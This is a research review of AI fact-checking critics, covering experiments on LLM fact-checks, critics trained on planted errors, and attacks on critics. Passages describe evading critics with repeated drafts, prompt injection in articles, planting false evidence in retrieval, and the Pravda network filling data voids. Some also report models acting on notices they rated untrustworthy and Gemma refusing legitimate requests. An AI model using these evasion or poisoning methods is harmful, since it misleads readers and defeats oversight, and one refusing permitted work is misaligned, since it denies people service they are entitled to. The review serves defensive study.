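An accurate fact-check does no good if people ignore or misunderstand it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) report a randomised experiment with political headlines and fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but people who saw its fact-checks became no better, on average, at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people did help.

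The model's mistakes and uncertain answers explain much of this. People believed true headlines less when the model labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an uncertain answer. Expressing uncertainty can therefore do harm, perhaps because readers take "unsure" to mean that the claim survived a check.

Renault and colleagues got a more encouraging result with newer models. In their survey experiment, seeing a chatbot's fact-check improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. The two experiments used different models and different claims, so better fact-checks may explain the stronger result, but neither study can show that. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, so a critic may need a reputation for neutrality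 as well as a good record.

Corrections can also affect belief in claims they don't mention. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, and others in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons made people more sceptical of true information. A critic that only finds fault could contribute to both problems.

Showing people arguments for both sides may help them more than showing them arguments for one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Some read a debate between two AI systems defending opposite answers, and others talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. Overall, debate improved accuracy by about 10 percent more than the single adviser did. The gain was 15.2 percent for people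 with mainstream views on the pandemic and 4.7 percent for sceptics.

Carro and colleagues found that people judge unfamiliar technologies better after a debate, and this result extends that finding to a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The gain was smallest among the people it would be most important for a public critic to reach. The researchers could also look up whether each claim was true, so the study does not show what debate would do when the evidence is still unclear.

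### Why most flags could be wrong

As with Davidson's detector, the reliability of a critic's flags depends on how common false claims are. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000,000 posts are false, and a critic flags 90 percent of the false posts and 5 percent of the true ones. It would correctly flag 9,000 posts and wrongly flag 49,500, so only about 15 percent of its flags would be right.

If 10 percent of the posts were false, as they might be during a propaganda campaign, two-thirds of the flags would be right. If 1 percent were false, a critic that still caught 90 percent of the false posts would have to flag no more than one in a thousand true posts for 90 percent of its flags to be right.

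Developers can improve these odds by ranking the posts first, by having the critic abstain when it is uncertain, or by having people review the flags. The figures below are invented, but they show roughly what each method does:

- Ranking selects the 50,000 most doubtful posts, which include 7,000 of the 10,000 false ones, and the critic checks only those.
- Abstention lowers the critic's catch rate to 60 percent but cuts its mistaken flags to 0.5 percent of true posts.
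- Human reviewers approve 80 percent of the correct flags and 10 percent of the mistaken ones.

| Method | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic alone, every post | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Ranking, then critic | 6,300 | 2,150 | 75% |
| Critic that abstains | 6,000 | 4,950 | 55% |
| Critic, then human review | 7,200 | 4,950 | 59% |
| All three together | 3,360 | 22 | 99% |

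Using all three makes nearly every flag correct, but it misses two-thirds of the false posts. If each flag needs ten ratings and a rating takes a minute and a half, as Purnell assumes, reviewing all 58,500 flags from the critic alone would take over 14,000 hours. Using ranking and abstention first would cut that to about 1,100 hours.

The combination probably works less well than the table shows. The true posts that remain after ranking are the ones that look false, so the critic will wrongly flag more than its usual share of them. If it flagged 15 percent of them instead of 5, only about half of the flags in the second row would be right. A well-written mistake may also fool the reviewers for the same reason the critic missed it.

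The Community Writer already works this way. In June 2026 its largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. A ranking model kept 116,649 of them, and the AI drafted notes for 76,787. Other models then rejected most of the drafts, leaving notes on 8,981 posts for the raters, who approved notes on 946. The system also monitors incoming ratings and deletes a note that seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Li and Bakker's writer also declined 29 percent of posts because people probably wouldn't find them misleading, and another 7 percent for lack of evidence.

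These filters reduce needless corrections, and staying silent avoids the trouble that ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts caused. But the filters also select for notes that raters will approve. The ranking model skips posts with too few viewers to produce ten ratings, however false the posts are. A critic built like this would miss most of the kind of campaign Augenstein and colleagues feared, in which one claim is spread through thousands of little-read posts, unless X could safely reuse one approved note on all of them.

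## Does practice on invented errors teach a critic to catch real ones?

A critic that trains against a deceiver model practises on errors the deceiver invented. To be useful online, it also has to catch the mistakes and falsehoods that people spread, which may look different. Researchers have partly tested whether the skill carries over, using summaries, computer code, news articles and scam messages. The results are more encouraging for code than for news.

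### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. The models learned to imitate critiques written by people, mostly of model-written summaries. Paid labellers then looked for flaws in new summaries. Those given up to eight of the models' suggestions found about 50 percent more flaws than those given none.

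The labellers might have accepted bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the intended flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. That is about two-thirds more often, with a fairly wide margin of error, although the figure given in the paper's introduction is 50 percent. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted labellers' objections valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted labellers', so the suggestions barely lowered the quality of the objections.

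This critic had learned mainly from ordinary mistakes, and it helped people find deliberate ones. A critic trained against a deceiver learns from deliberate mistakes and has to catch ordinary ones. Summaries are also unusually easy to check because the labellers had the original passage, whereas someone checking a post about crime rarely has the police records.

Saunders and colleagues released the misleading summaries along with the intended flaws, so other researchers can test their critics on them.

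### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

A model can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without being able to explain why. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used its written critiques, after people had judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was. If the scores pick better answers than the critiques do, the model is probably detecting problems it doesn't put into words.

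The scores picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same in larger models. Scores also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. A public critic whose scores are better than its critiques might correctly give a post a low score but have no useful objection to show the reader.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that some of the gap may arise because the model recognised individual labellers' writing styles and learned whose summaries tended to be worse. Its scores would then be right fairly often without the model understanding any flaw it could explain.

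### Bugs planted in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic on planted errors. They paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. This rule wasn't strict, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

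The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. People acted as the deceiver by planting the bugs, but McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do this instead. Chen and colleagues later did something similar with steps in mathematical solutions.

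CriticGPT was tested on new planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a human reviewer had already caught. Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time for planted bugs and 63 percent for natural bugs. The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

The best evidence for planting errors comes from McAleese and colleagues, whose critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs when trained only on unaltered code, according to automated grading by GPT-4. They suspect this was because raters with no known bug to look for often disagreed about which critique was better, which made the reward less reliable. If they are right, planted bugs helped mainly because raters knew which bug to look for, not because the bugs were especially like real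 ones.

The planted bugs differed quite a lot from natural ones. They were more severe and harder for people to catch. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues partly fixed this with a search procedure that makes the critic write more comments and keeps the critiques that the reward model scores highest. ChatGPT had also received more training than CriticGPT, and CriticGPT beat a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer to its own.

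The test on natural bugs leaves out any that reviewers had missed, but another experiment covered some missed errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it flagged a problem, people rechecked the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Second reviewers without critiques rated only 6 percent of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 24 percent covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, but it suggests that some of the skill carried over from code to other subjects.

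### False alarms

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly identified that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also flagged a trivial problem, that the program could open files only for reading.

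When CriticGPT wrote more comments, it caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. People who edited its critiques removed many of the bad comments, and these human-model teams balanced thoroughness and accuracy better than the model alone. An automated critic of online claims would need similar editing, because most posts are probably not false and any of them could draw a false alarm.

Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly improve people's judgments of difficult competition programs in a test that gave them 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct. The researchers had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution, so a critic with more computing power might have done better.

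### Errors that experts identified

Both of these critics are now several generations old. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on errors that specialists had checked. Its five datasets contain both natural and planted errors.

| Dataset | Subject | Source of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions |
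| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for assigned answers, half of them wrong |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry and physics | Flaws that GPT-4 planted and experts usually revised |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | Flaws that GPT-4 planted and the researchers reviewed |
| Python650 | Programming | Bugs that GPT-4 planted, and faulty arguments about the code |

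Models had to label each solution as flawed or not and identify any error. On the medical, mathematical and science questions, the best models were about equally good at spotting flawed solutions. But GPT-4o was much worse than the others at naming the flaw, so the gap Saunders and colleagues had measured persisted in some models. A benchmark with only "true" or "false" answers would not reveal this weakness.

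Almost all the models beat an individual clinician on the medical questions. The clinician correctly judged 58 percent of GPT-4's answers and named the same problem as the reference expert in 34 percent of the flawed answers. The questions were hard, chosen because GPT-4 usually got them wrong, and clinicians typically spent 29 minutes on each. Another model, Claude, decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which could have favoured some writing styles over others.

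Experts also disagreed about what counted as an error. About a fifth of the sentences in the legal and surgical arguments drew an objection from only one reviewer, so Recchia and colleagues left those sentences out of the tests. Outside mathematics, then, even specialists who check a text sentence by sentence leave some sentences without an agreed answer.

The models had particular trouble with arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Some of the programming arguments were right about whether a program worked but gave a bad explanation. Both models and human programmers often missed these mistakes, and the human baseline matched the reference explanation only 26 percent of the time. Training against a sneaky prover would give a critic little practice at catching them, because the prover gets its highest rewards for wrong answers. People online often defend true claims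 with bad arguments, so a critic should be able to reject the argument without calling the claim false.

*FindTheFlaws* tests existing models but doesn't examine whether training a critic on one kind of error helps it catch another. Researchers could use its data to find out, for example by training a critic on the planted science errors and testing it on the natural medical ones. They would have to account for the change of subject, which could make the medical errors harder to catch even if the training worked.

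### Fake news made for practice

Researchers have tried the equivalent experiment with news, using classifiers that label an article real or fake without explaining why. For *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, Huang and McKeown (2022) first read roughly 40 articles from websites that spread false claims. More than 55 percent mixed true and false information, often with only one or two false claims per article. Earlier fake news generators had made up most of the text, so their articles were poor practice for detecting these mixtures.

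Huang and McKeown instead took real articles and had a model replace one of the most important sentences in each. They rewarded the model for writing something the original sentence didn't imply, since otherwise the replacement might just be a paraphrase. In some articles, they added emotive wording or an invented quotation from an authority, both common in real propaganda. Crowd workers then checked that the new sentences were inaccurate.

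The table shows how well one detector recognised human-written fake news after training on different sets of invented articles. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 means the detector ranks every fake article as more suspicious than every real one.

| Training articles | PolitiFact test | Snopes test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes written by Grover | 57.7 | 48.4 |
| One-sentence fakes, unchecked | 60.4 | 51.5 |
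| One-sentence fakes, checked by people | 65.3 | 53.0 |

More realistic fakes clearly helped, but the detector was still barely better than guessing on the Snopes articles. The PolitiFact score fell to 61.8 without the quotations and emotive wording, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the style of propaganda, which can accompany true claims too.

Huang and McKeown also trained a detector on real examples of fake news from Snopes and tested it on PolitiFact. It did better than detectors trained on their invented articles. Adding more invented articles helped until there were about five times as many, but scores then levelled off well below those of the detector trained on real examples. They released the articles and the detectors but kept the generator private because of the risk of misuse.

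### Learning who wrote it

A critic might learn to recognise the deceiver's style instead of its errors. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, showed how easily this happens. They trained detectors on different mixtures of real and fake celebrity news, some written by people and some by ChatGPT.

In one training mixture, half the real articles were human-written and half were ChatGPT paraphrases, but ChatGPT had written all the fakes. The resulting detector caught only 26 percent of human-written fakes. When people had written all the training fakes instead, it caught 80 percent of human-written fakes but only 20 percent of ChatGPT's. The detector had apparently learned to treat authorship as a clue to whether a story was true. Schuster and colleagues had found a related problem with Grover's detector, which was much better at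 recognising machine-written text than falsehoods.

If every article in the training set has the same kind of author, a detector can't use authorship to tell real from fake. A detector trained only on human-written news caught ChatGPT's fakes almost as well as human ones, but one trained only on ChatGPT's real and fake articles often accepted human-written fakes as real. This counts against training a critic entirely on a deceiver's output, although these detectors were small classifiers with no access to outside evidence.

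In mathematics, Kirchner and colleagues reduced the problem of style by changing the prover's reward. A similar change could stop a critic of articles from telling the deceiver's two roles apart by style, but it wouldn't make the invented falsehoods resemble the ones people write.

### Logic games

Logic exercises avoid the need to collect falsehoods. *LogicJitter*, an anonymous conference submission, describes training small models on automatically generated games, half of which contain a mistake. In one game, a solution gives the value of 7x³ as 770 when x is 7, although the correct answer is 2,401. An imaginary group then calls the solution fine, and the model has to decide whether the group is right. Other games involve chains of causes, rules of grammar and the positions of objects. The researchers hoped that practice with logic would help the models resist common fallacies and biases.

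They mixed the games with ordinary training data for checking claims. The figures below are for GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

| Training data | Accuracy on health claims | Accuracy on Wikipedia claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims only | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| Claims and games without errors | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Claims and games with errors | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Health claims and human-labelled Wikipedia claims | 68.2% | Not applicable |

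The planted errors seem to have made a large difference for the health claims but almost none for the Wikipedia claims. Human-labelled data did slightly better than the games on the health claims, though the games were much cheaper to produce.

The results are too erratic to show much more than that. When the researchers replaced half of the health claims with games, accuracy on health was 79.9 percent, higher than with all of the claims included. When they replaced all the health claims, it fell to 55.9 percent, while training on human-labelled Wikipedia claims alone gave 79.1 percent. On the Wikipedia test, adding a few games gave 93.0 percent accuracy, but adding more lowered it to 59.7 percent. So the games may be a useful supplement, but the model learned little about real claims from them alone.

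The health and Wikipedia tests also provided evidence with each claim, so the model only had to determine whether the evidence supported it. This task is closer to a logic exercise than to most online fact-checking, where finding the evidence is a large part of the work.

### False notices and real scams

The strongest result for training on invented misinformation comes from a test of AI assistants that can take actions. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants would act on false notices, such as by sending a payment or giving out login details. All the actions were simulated.

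Researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to refuse 249 invented false notices and act on 249 genuine ones. A control version received the same amount of training on genuine notices only. The researchers then tested the models on 204 real examples, a mix of scam text messages and false claims from fact-checking archives. In some tests, the model first rated how credible the message was.

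| Model and test | No extra training | Genuine notices only | False and genuine notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

The figures show how often each model carried out the harmful action. When the models rated the message first, practice on invented notices greatly reduced harm from real ones. The benefit was smaller without the rating, and for Llama it varied so much between training runs that the true effect could be zero. Gemma became overcautious when it rated messages first, completing 83.9 percent of legitimate requests, compared with 99.3 percent for the control.

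Comparison with the control models exaggerates the benefit, because training only on genuine notices made them more willing to act on any notice. Compared with the untrained models, the reductions are smaller but still large in the tests with a rating. The control models also never practised refusing, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from recognising falsehoods and how much from learning that refusal was an option.

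Refusing to act on a notice is also different from explaining what is wrong with it, and the training did not require the models to give a reader a reason for doubt. Before training, the five models that Kanaan and colleagues tested acted on between 27 and 99 percent of the invented notices that they themselves rated untrustworthy, so a low rating did not reliably stop them.

An earlier stage of the project shows how hard it can be to invent misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues had models write misleading stories and kept the ones that another model rated credible and worth sharing. When people examined 150 of the accepted stories, they judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. Filtering for credibility alone had kept mostly true stories, so the researchers had to write a separate set of notices that were false by design. A deceiver trained on public issues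 could fail in the same way unless someone checked that its claims were false.

### Invented errors or real falsehoods?

None of these experiments compares a critic trained against a deceiver with a critic trained on real falsehoods. The closest comparisons involve classifiers, and their invented examples came from generators that did not adapt as the detector improved. Training on real examples generally worked better. Huang and McKeown's detector benefited more from real examples of fake news, and the detectors that Su and colleagues trained on human-written news handled unfamiliar fakes better. In *LogicJitter*, training on human-labelled claims improved the model's performance on health claims far more than training on games alone did.

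Kanaan and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding warnings with examples of misinformation to Gemma 2 27B's prompt before it judged other texts. Invented examples made it worse at distinguishing generated stories from genuine information, while examples from fact-checkers made it better. A warning with no examples helped nearly as much. But many of the "misleading" stories in this test were true, so the result may be weak evidence about detecting falsehoods.

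In the code experiment, planted bugs produced a much better critic than unaltered code did, but the unaltered code had no labelled bugs. Planted errors are therefore probably better for training than real errors that nobody has identified, and real errors with good labels are probably better still. A developer with a large archive of fact-checks should use it, and add a deceiver's examples where the archive has few.

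A proper comparison would train two copies of the same model for the same amount of time, one against a deceiver and one on an archive of fact-checked falsehoods. Fact-checkers would then grade both copies' objections to a mix of accurate and false claims. The claims would need to be recent so that the archive-trained critic couldn't rely on memorized rulings.

### When there is no broken step

Even a very good critic of reasoning could miss much of what misleads people online. Suppose a post about a vaccine trial says that 100 of 1,000 unvaccinated people fell ill and 20 of 1,000 vaccinated people did, and concludes that the vaccine prevented 20 percent of cases. The correct figure is 80 percent. A critic can find this error without looking anything up, and a sneaky prover would give it plenty of practice on similar ones.

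Suppose a post correctly says that 60 of the 100 people in hospital with the disease are vaccinated. Many readers will conclude that the vaccine doesn't work. But if 900,000 people in the region are vaccinated and 100,000 are not, one in 15,000 vaccinated people is in hospital, compared with one in 2,500 unvaccinated people, so the unvaccinated are six times as likely to be there. The post contains no false number or faulty calculation, so the critic has to realise that the vaccination rate matters and then find it.

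If a post says without support that a minister secretly owns shares in a drug company, there may be no reasoning to examine, and the critic needs company records or good reporting. The critic also needs outside evidence for many articles like those Huang and McKeown read, in which one false statement appears among accurate ones. Like the sneaky prover's later work, these articles have a single hidden flaw, but reading the rest of the article carefully may not reveal it.

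Developers could plant some of these faults too. They could delete the vaccination rate from an accurate report on the vaccine, ask the critic what was missing, and reward it if its answer matched the deleted text. Such an omission would be closer to real selective reporting than a wrong sum is, although people often disagree about which context a political claim needs.

Researchers already train detectors of misleading photo captions on invented examples. A common form of misinformation is an old picture captioned as a recent event. *Synthetic Misinformers* (2023) compares ways of generating such examples automatically, by pairing a real picture with the wrong caption or by changing the names in a caption, and tests the resulting detectors on real misinformation. Among detectors trained on changed names, those that read only the caption could outperform those that also saw the picture. Presumably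 the altered captions contained clues that they were fake, so a detector could do well in training without learning to compare the caption with the picture.

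## Does the same technique help the deceiver or the critic more?

In the prover-verifier game, both sides improve. The researchers decide which model trains next and for how long, and they know the correct answers, but nobody has that control on the internet.

A propagandist can also defeat a critic without writing a better argument. They can spread a claim before any evidence against it exists, plant false evidence for the critic to find, or reach people who never see the critic's objections.

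### A critic to practise on

A propagandist could train a deceiver model against a public critic. Even if the critic returned only a pass or fail, that would be enough to tell which drafts to keep. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* cites several studies in which attackers used a detector's explanations or a fact-checker's feedback to write text meant to evade them. A written objection reveals more than a score, so the explanations that help readers also help someone trying to evade the critic.

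Repeated attempts help even if the propagandist learns nothing from them. Suppose a critic misses 5 percent of false articles, and each draft's chance of getting through is independent of the others. With five drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 23 percent, and with fifty it is 92 percent. Rewrites of one article share the same falsehood, so the true figures are probably lower, but a limit on submissions would clearly help the critic.

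Changing a text to satisfy a critic can also make it more accurate, as when the critic objects that a crime figure is ten times too high and the writer corrects it. A propagandist benefits only if a draft can pass with its falsehood intact, which is much harder when the critic compares the figure with police records than when it reacts to the article's tone.

Keeping the critic secret would give limited protection. The survey describes short phrases that distort the judgements of several different models, so a weakness found in one model may also exist in a critic that no outsider has seen. An article can also contain instructions to the model checking it, an attack called prompt injection. Outside researchers can look for these weaknesses only if they can test the critic. Developers can then train it on the attacks they find, much as some researchers have trained detectors on fake news rewritten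 in different styles. The best compromise is probably to publish the critic's standards, past verdicts and test results, but limit how many unpublished drafts anyone can submit.

### The stronger model and the last move

Large platforms can afford better models than most propagandists, who would probably use open-weight models that are a few months behind. But a propagandist runs the deceiver once for each article, while the critic has to read everything people post. At four cents a post, checking 100 million posts a day with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $4 million a day, so a platform would probably screen most of them with something much cheaper. A strong deceiver may then face a weak critic, and a critic can be too small for this, as Kirchner and colleagues found with their smallest verifiers.

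The order of moves also matters, because propagandists can adapt to a critic after its operator releases it. Anil and colleagues proved that the game works when the verifier moves first, but their proof assumes that the verifier prepares for the best possible reply. A public critic is trained only against the replies its developers thought to try.

After an article is published, its text stays the same while the critic gets new training and evidence, so the critic's operator can recheck old articles and catch what the critic missed. This favours the critic on claims that circulate for years, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism, but does little about a rumour that spreads the night before an election.

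### When the evidence is late

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news. The best chatbot answered 95.6 percent correctly. In over 70 percent of the errors, the chatbot either failed to find the relevant report or answered from a different source with different facts. When chatbots found the right source, they almost always answered correctly.

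Practice against a deceiver wouldn't fix most of those errors, because better reasoning can't supply a missing report. The gaps were worst in Hindi. Chatbots averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on Hindi news and about 90 percent on news from the other five BBC services, and the site they cited most often for Hindi questions was English Wikipedia. A propagandist writing in Hindi would therefore face a weaker critic, and presumably an even weaker one in languages with fewer news sites.

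The researchers also added a false detail to some of the questions. Four models that had scored between 88 and 96 percent did much worse, with Grok 4 falling to 70 percent and GPT-5 to 19 percent. This test is closer to a critic's job, since a false post also presents its error as fact. But a critic mainly has to notice the error, and some models did that better than their final answers suggest. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly.

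The BBC questions had a reliable report to find, but in a fast-moving event there may be none yet, and a liar doesn't have to wait for one. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks misinformation, found that false claims about events such as the Israel-Iran war reached chatbots before accurate reporting did. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false news claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the figure for January 2026 at just over 28 percent. That audit covered only ten claims, so the changes may partly reflect which claims NewsGuard chose.

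### When the evidence is false

A propagandist can also plant false evidence where a critic will find it. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) simulated this with systems that answer questions by searching a large collection of texts. For each question, the researchers added false text written by GPT-3.5. This text made up at most about 0.1 percent of the collection. In one system, articles supporting the wrong answers cut accuracy from 41 to 33 percent. Plain restatements of the wrong answers, not written to look like real articles, cut it to 15 percent. The largest relative fall in accuracy in any system was 87 percent.

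The plain restatements would hardly persuade a person, so corrupting a critic's evidence may not require a model trained to produce false reasoning. However, the test was severe because the researchers knew every question in advance and these early systems had no way to judge which passages were true.

More recent attacks target fact-checkers directly. The survey of misinformation research describes Fact2Fiction, which tailors false evidence to the way an automated fact-checker splits a claim into parts. Other attacks make accurate documents harder to find. The survey lists eight kinds of attack on evidence, and for five of them it gives no purpose-built defence. AI companies may have unpublished ones.

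### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to do this on the real web is the Pravda network, a group of sites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, had told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". When Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time.

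A second audit, in April 2025, produced a much lower figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers citing the network came from narrow questions, mostly about details missing from mainstream news, rather than from questions about claims that reputable media had widely debunked.

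The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects with little reliable information. They found little sign of successful manipulation. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it. CREST's *Disinformation*, a research review, also finds that chatbots do not consistently repeat Russian propaganda.

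A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, because no reputable newspaper will have reported it. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state-aligned sites falsely said Russia had captured. Researchers asked Mistral Large about it eight times. Some answers said there was no evidence for the claim, and others stated it as fact.

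Two more studies looked at other Russian sources. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, investigated how often chatbots cite Russian state media, and The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* gives the figures. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports on a study by the think tank Demos that used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Wagner.

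| Study | Subject of the questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated them |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Pravda claims, both narrow and widely debunked | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | Nearly 20% cited Russian state-controlled outlets |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from the fake human rights group | 16.6% endorsed a claim or treated it as legitimate |
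| GDI | Data voids that Kremlin-aligned sites had filled | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated the claim |

These figures depend mostly on what the researchers asked and counted, so they do not show a rising trend. In the GDI study, many of the answers that repeated a claim also cast doubt on it. Only about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's presented the claim as true. Some of the models Demos tested were small or old, and OpenAI said its own had been available only to developers and had since been retired.

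Ordinary users may rarely ask about such obscure claims, but a critic would have to deal with them all the time, because people want help with the claims they can't find in the news. The higher figures may therefore be a better guide to the risk for critics.

A critic's other sources can also contain this material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, where people had used its articles both to debunk and to justify pro-Kremlin claims. The network was still spreading material from sanctioned outlets in April 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

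Some of this is a failure of reasoning that training might fix. Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025), in *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*, gave seven prompts to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o cited articles from the Pravda network in five answers and o3 did so in two, although both models could explain that the network was unreliable. Seven prompts are too few to estimate a meaningful rate, but the answers show that a model can have the right information about a source and fail to use it. A deceiver that cited bad sources could give a critic practice at checking them.

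Blocking the sites is simpler but may not be enough. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. The same claims had presumably spread to sites not on the list.

### Reaching readers in time

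A deceiver succeeds if some readers believe a false claim. A critic succeeds only if it catches the falsehood and readers see the objection early enough and trust it. The conspiracy experiments showed that AI can talk people into false beliefs about as well as out of them, so a critic can't assume the truth will be more persuasive.

Suppose 100,000 people see a false post, one in ten would believe it without a corrective note, and a note changes the minds of half the believers who see it. If the note appears after 70,000 people have read the post, it prevents 1,500 of the 10,000 false beliefs. If it appears after 20,000, it prevents 4,000. This leaves out the reposts a note prevents, but it shows that an accurate critic can prevent far fewer false beliefs when it is slow.

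Chatbots change this contest because they can give a propaganda site an audience it could not attract by itself. About 10 percent of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI. A growing trade, called generative engine optimisation, makes content more likely to appear in AI answers. Carl Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies doing this. Miller, who worked on the Demos study, does not accuse them of working for hostile states, but thinks such states could easily adopt their methods.

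The same channel is useful to a critic. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true is already looking for a correction and gets the answer at once, while a note on X appears only after raters have reviewed it.

### Who decides what is true?

Whoever keeps a list of excluded sites also decides what a critic can read. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods developers use to make AI models safe can also be used to censor and manipulate. These methods make a model behave as somebody intends, whether or not the intentions are good. They are writing about chatbots, but their argument applies at least as strongly to critics, which exist to judge what other people say.

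They describe three points at which a government or company can control a model:

| Point of control | Ordinary use | Misuse that Ball and Hackemann describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Removing unsafe pages and personal details | Chinese companies filter out politically "problematic" material |
| Later training | Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 questions that models must refuse, about half of them political |
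| Hidden instructions and output filters | Setting the model's role and blocking harmful answers | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

China is Ball and Hackemann's main example, but not the only one. Grok's political tone shifted after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with. The shift apparently came from changes to Grok's hidden instructions, some of which also led it to praise Hitler. Ball and Hackemann also report that the Trump administration has pressured AI companies, for example to remove instructions about diversity.

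Censorship can also contaminate evidence, as the Pravda network does by adding falsehoods to the web. Western models censor themselves to some extent when people ask questions in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in it. A critic that searches for evidence could miss the facts that censors have removed from the web, with no sign that anything is missing.

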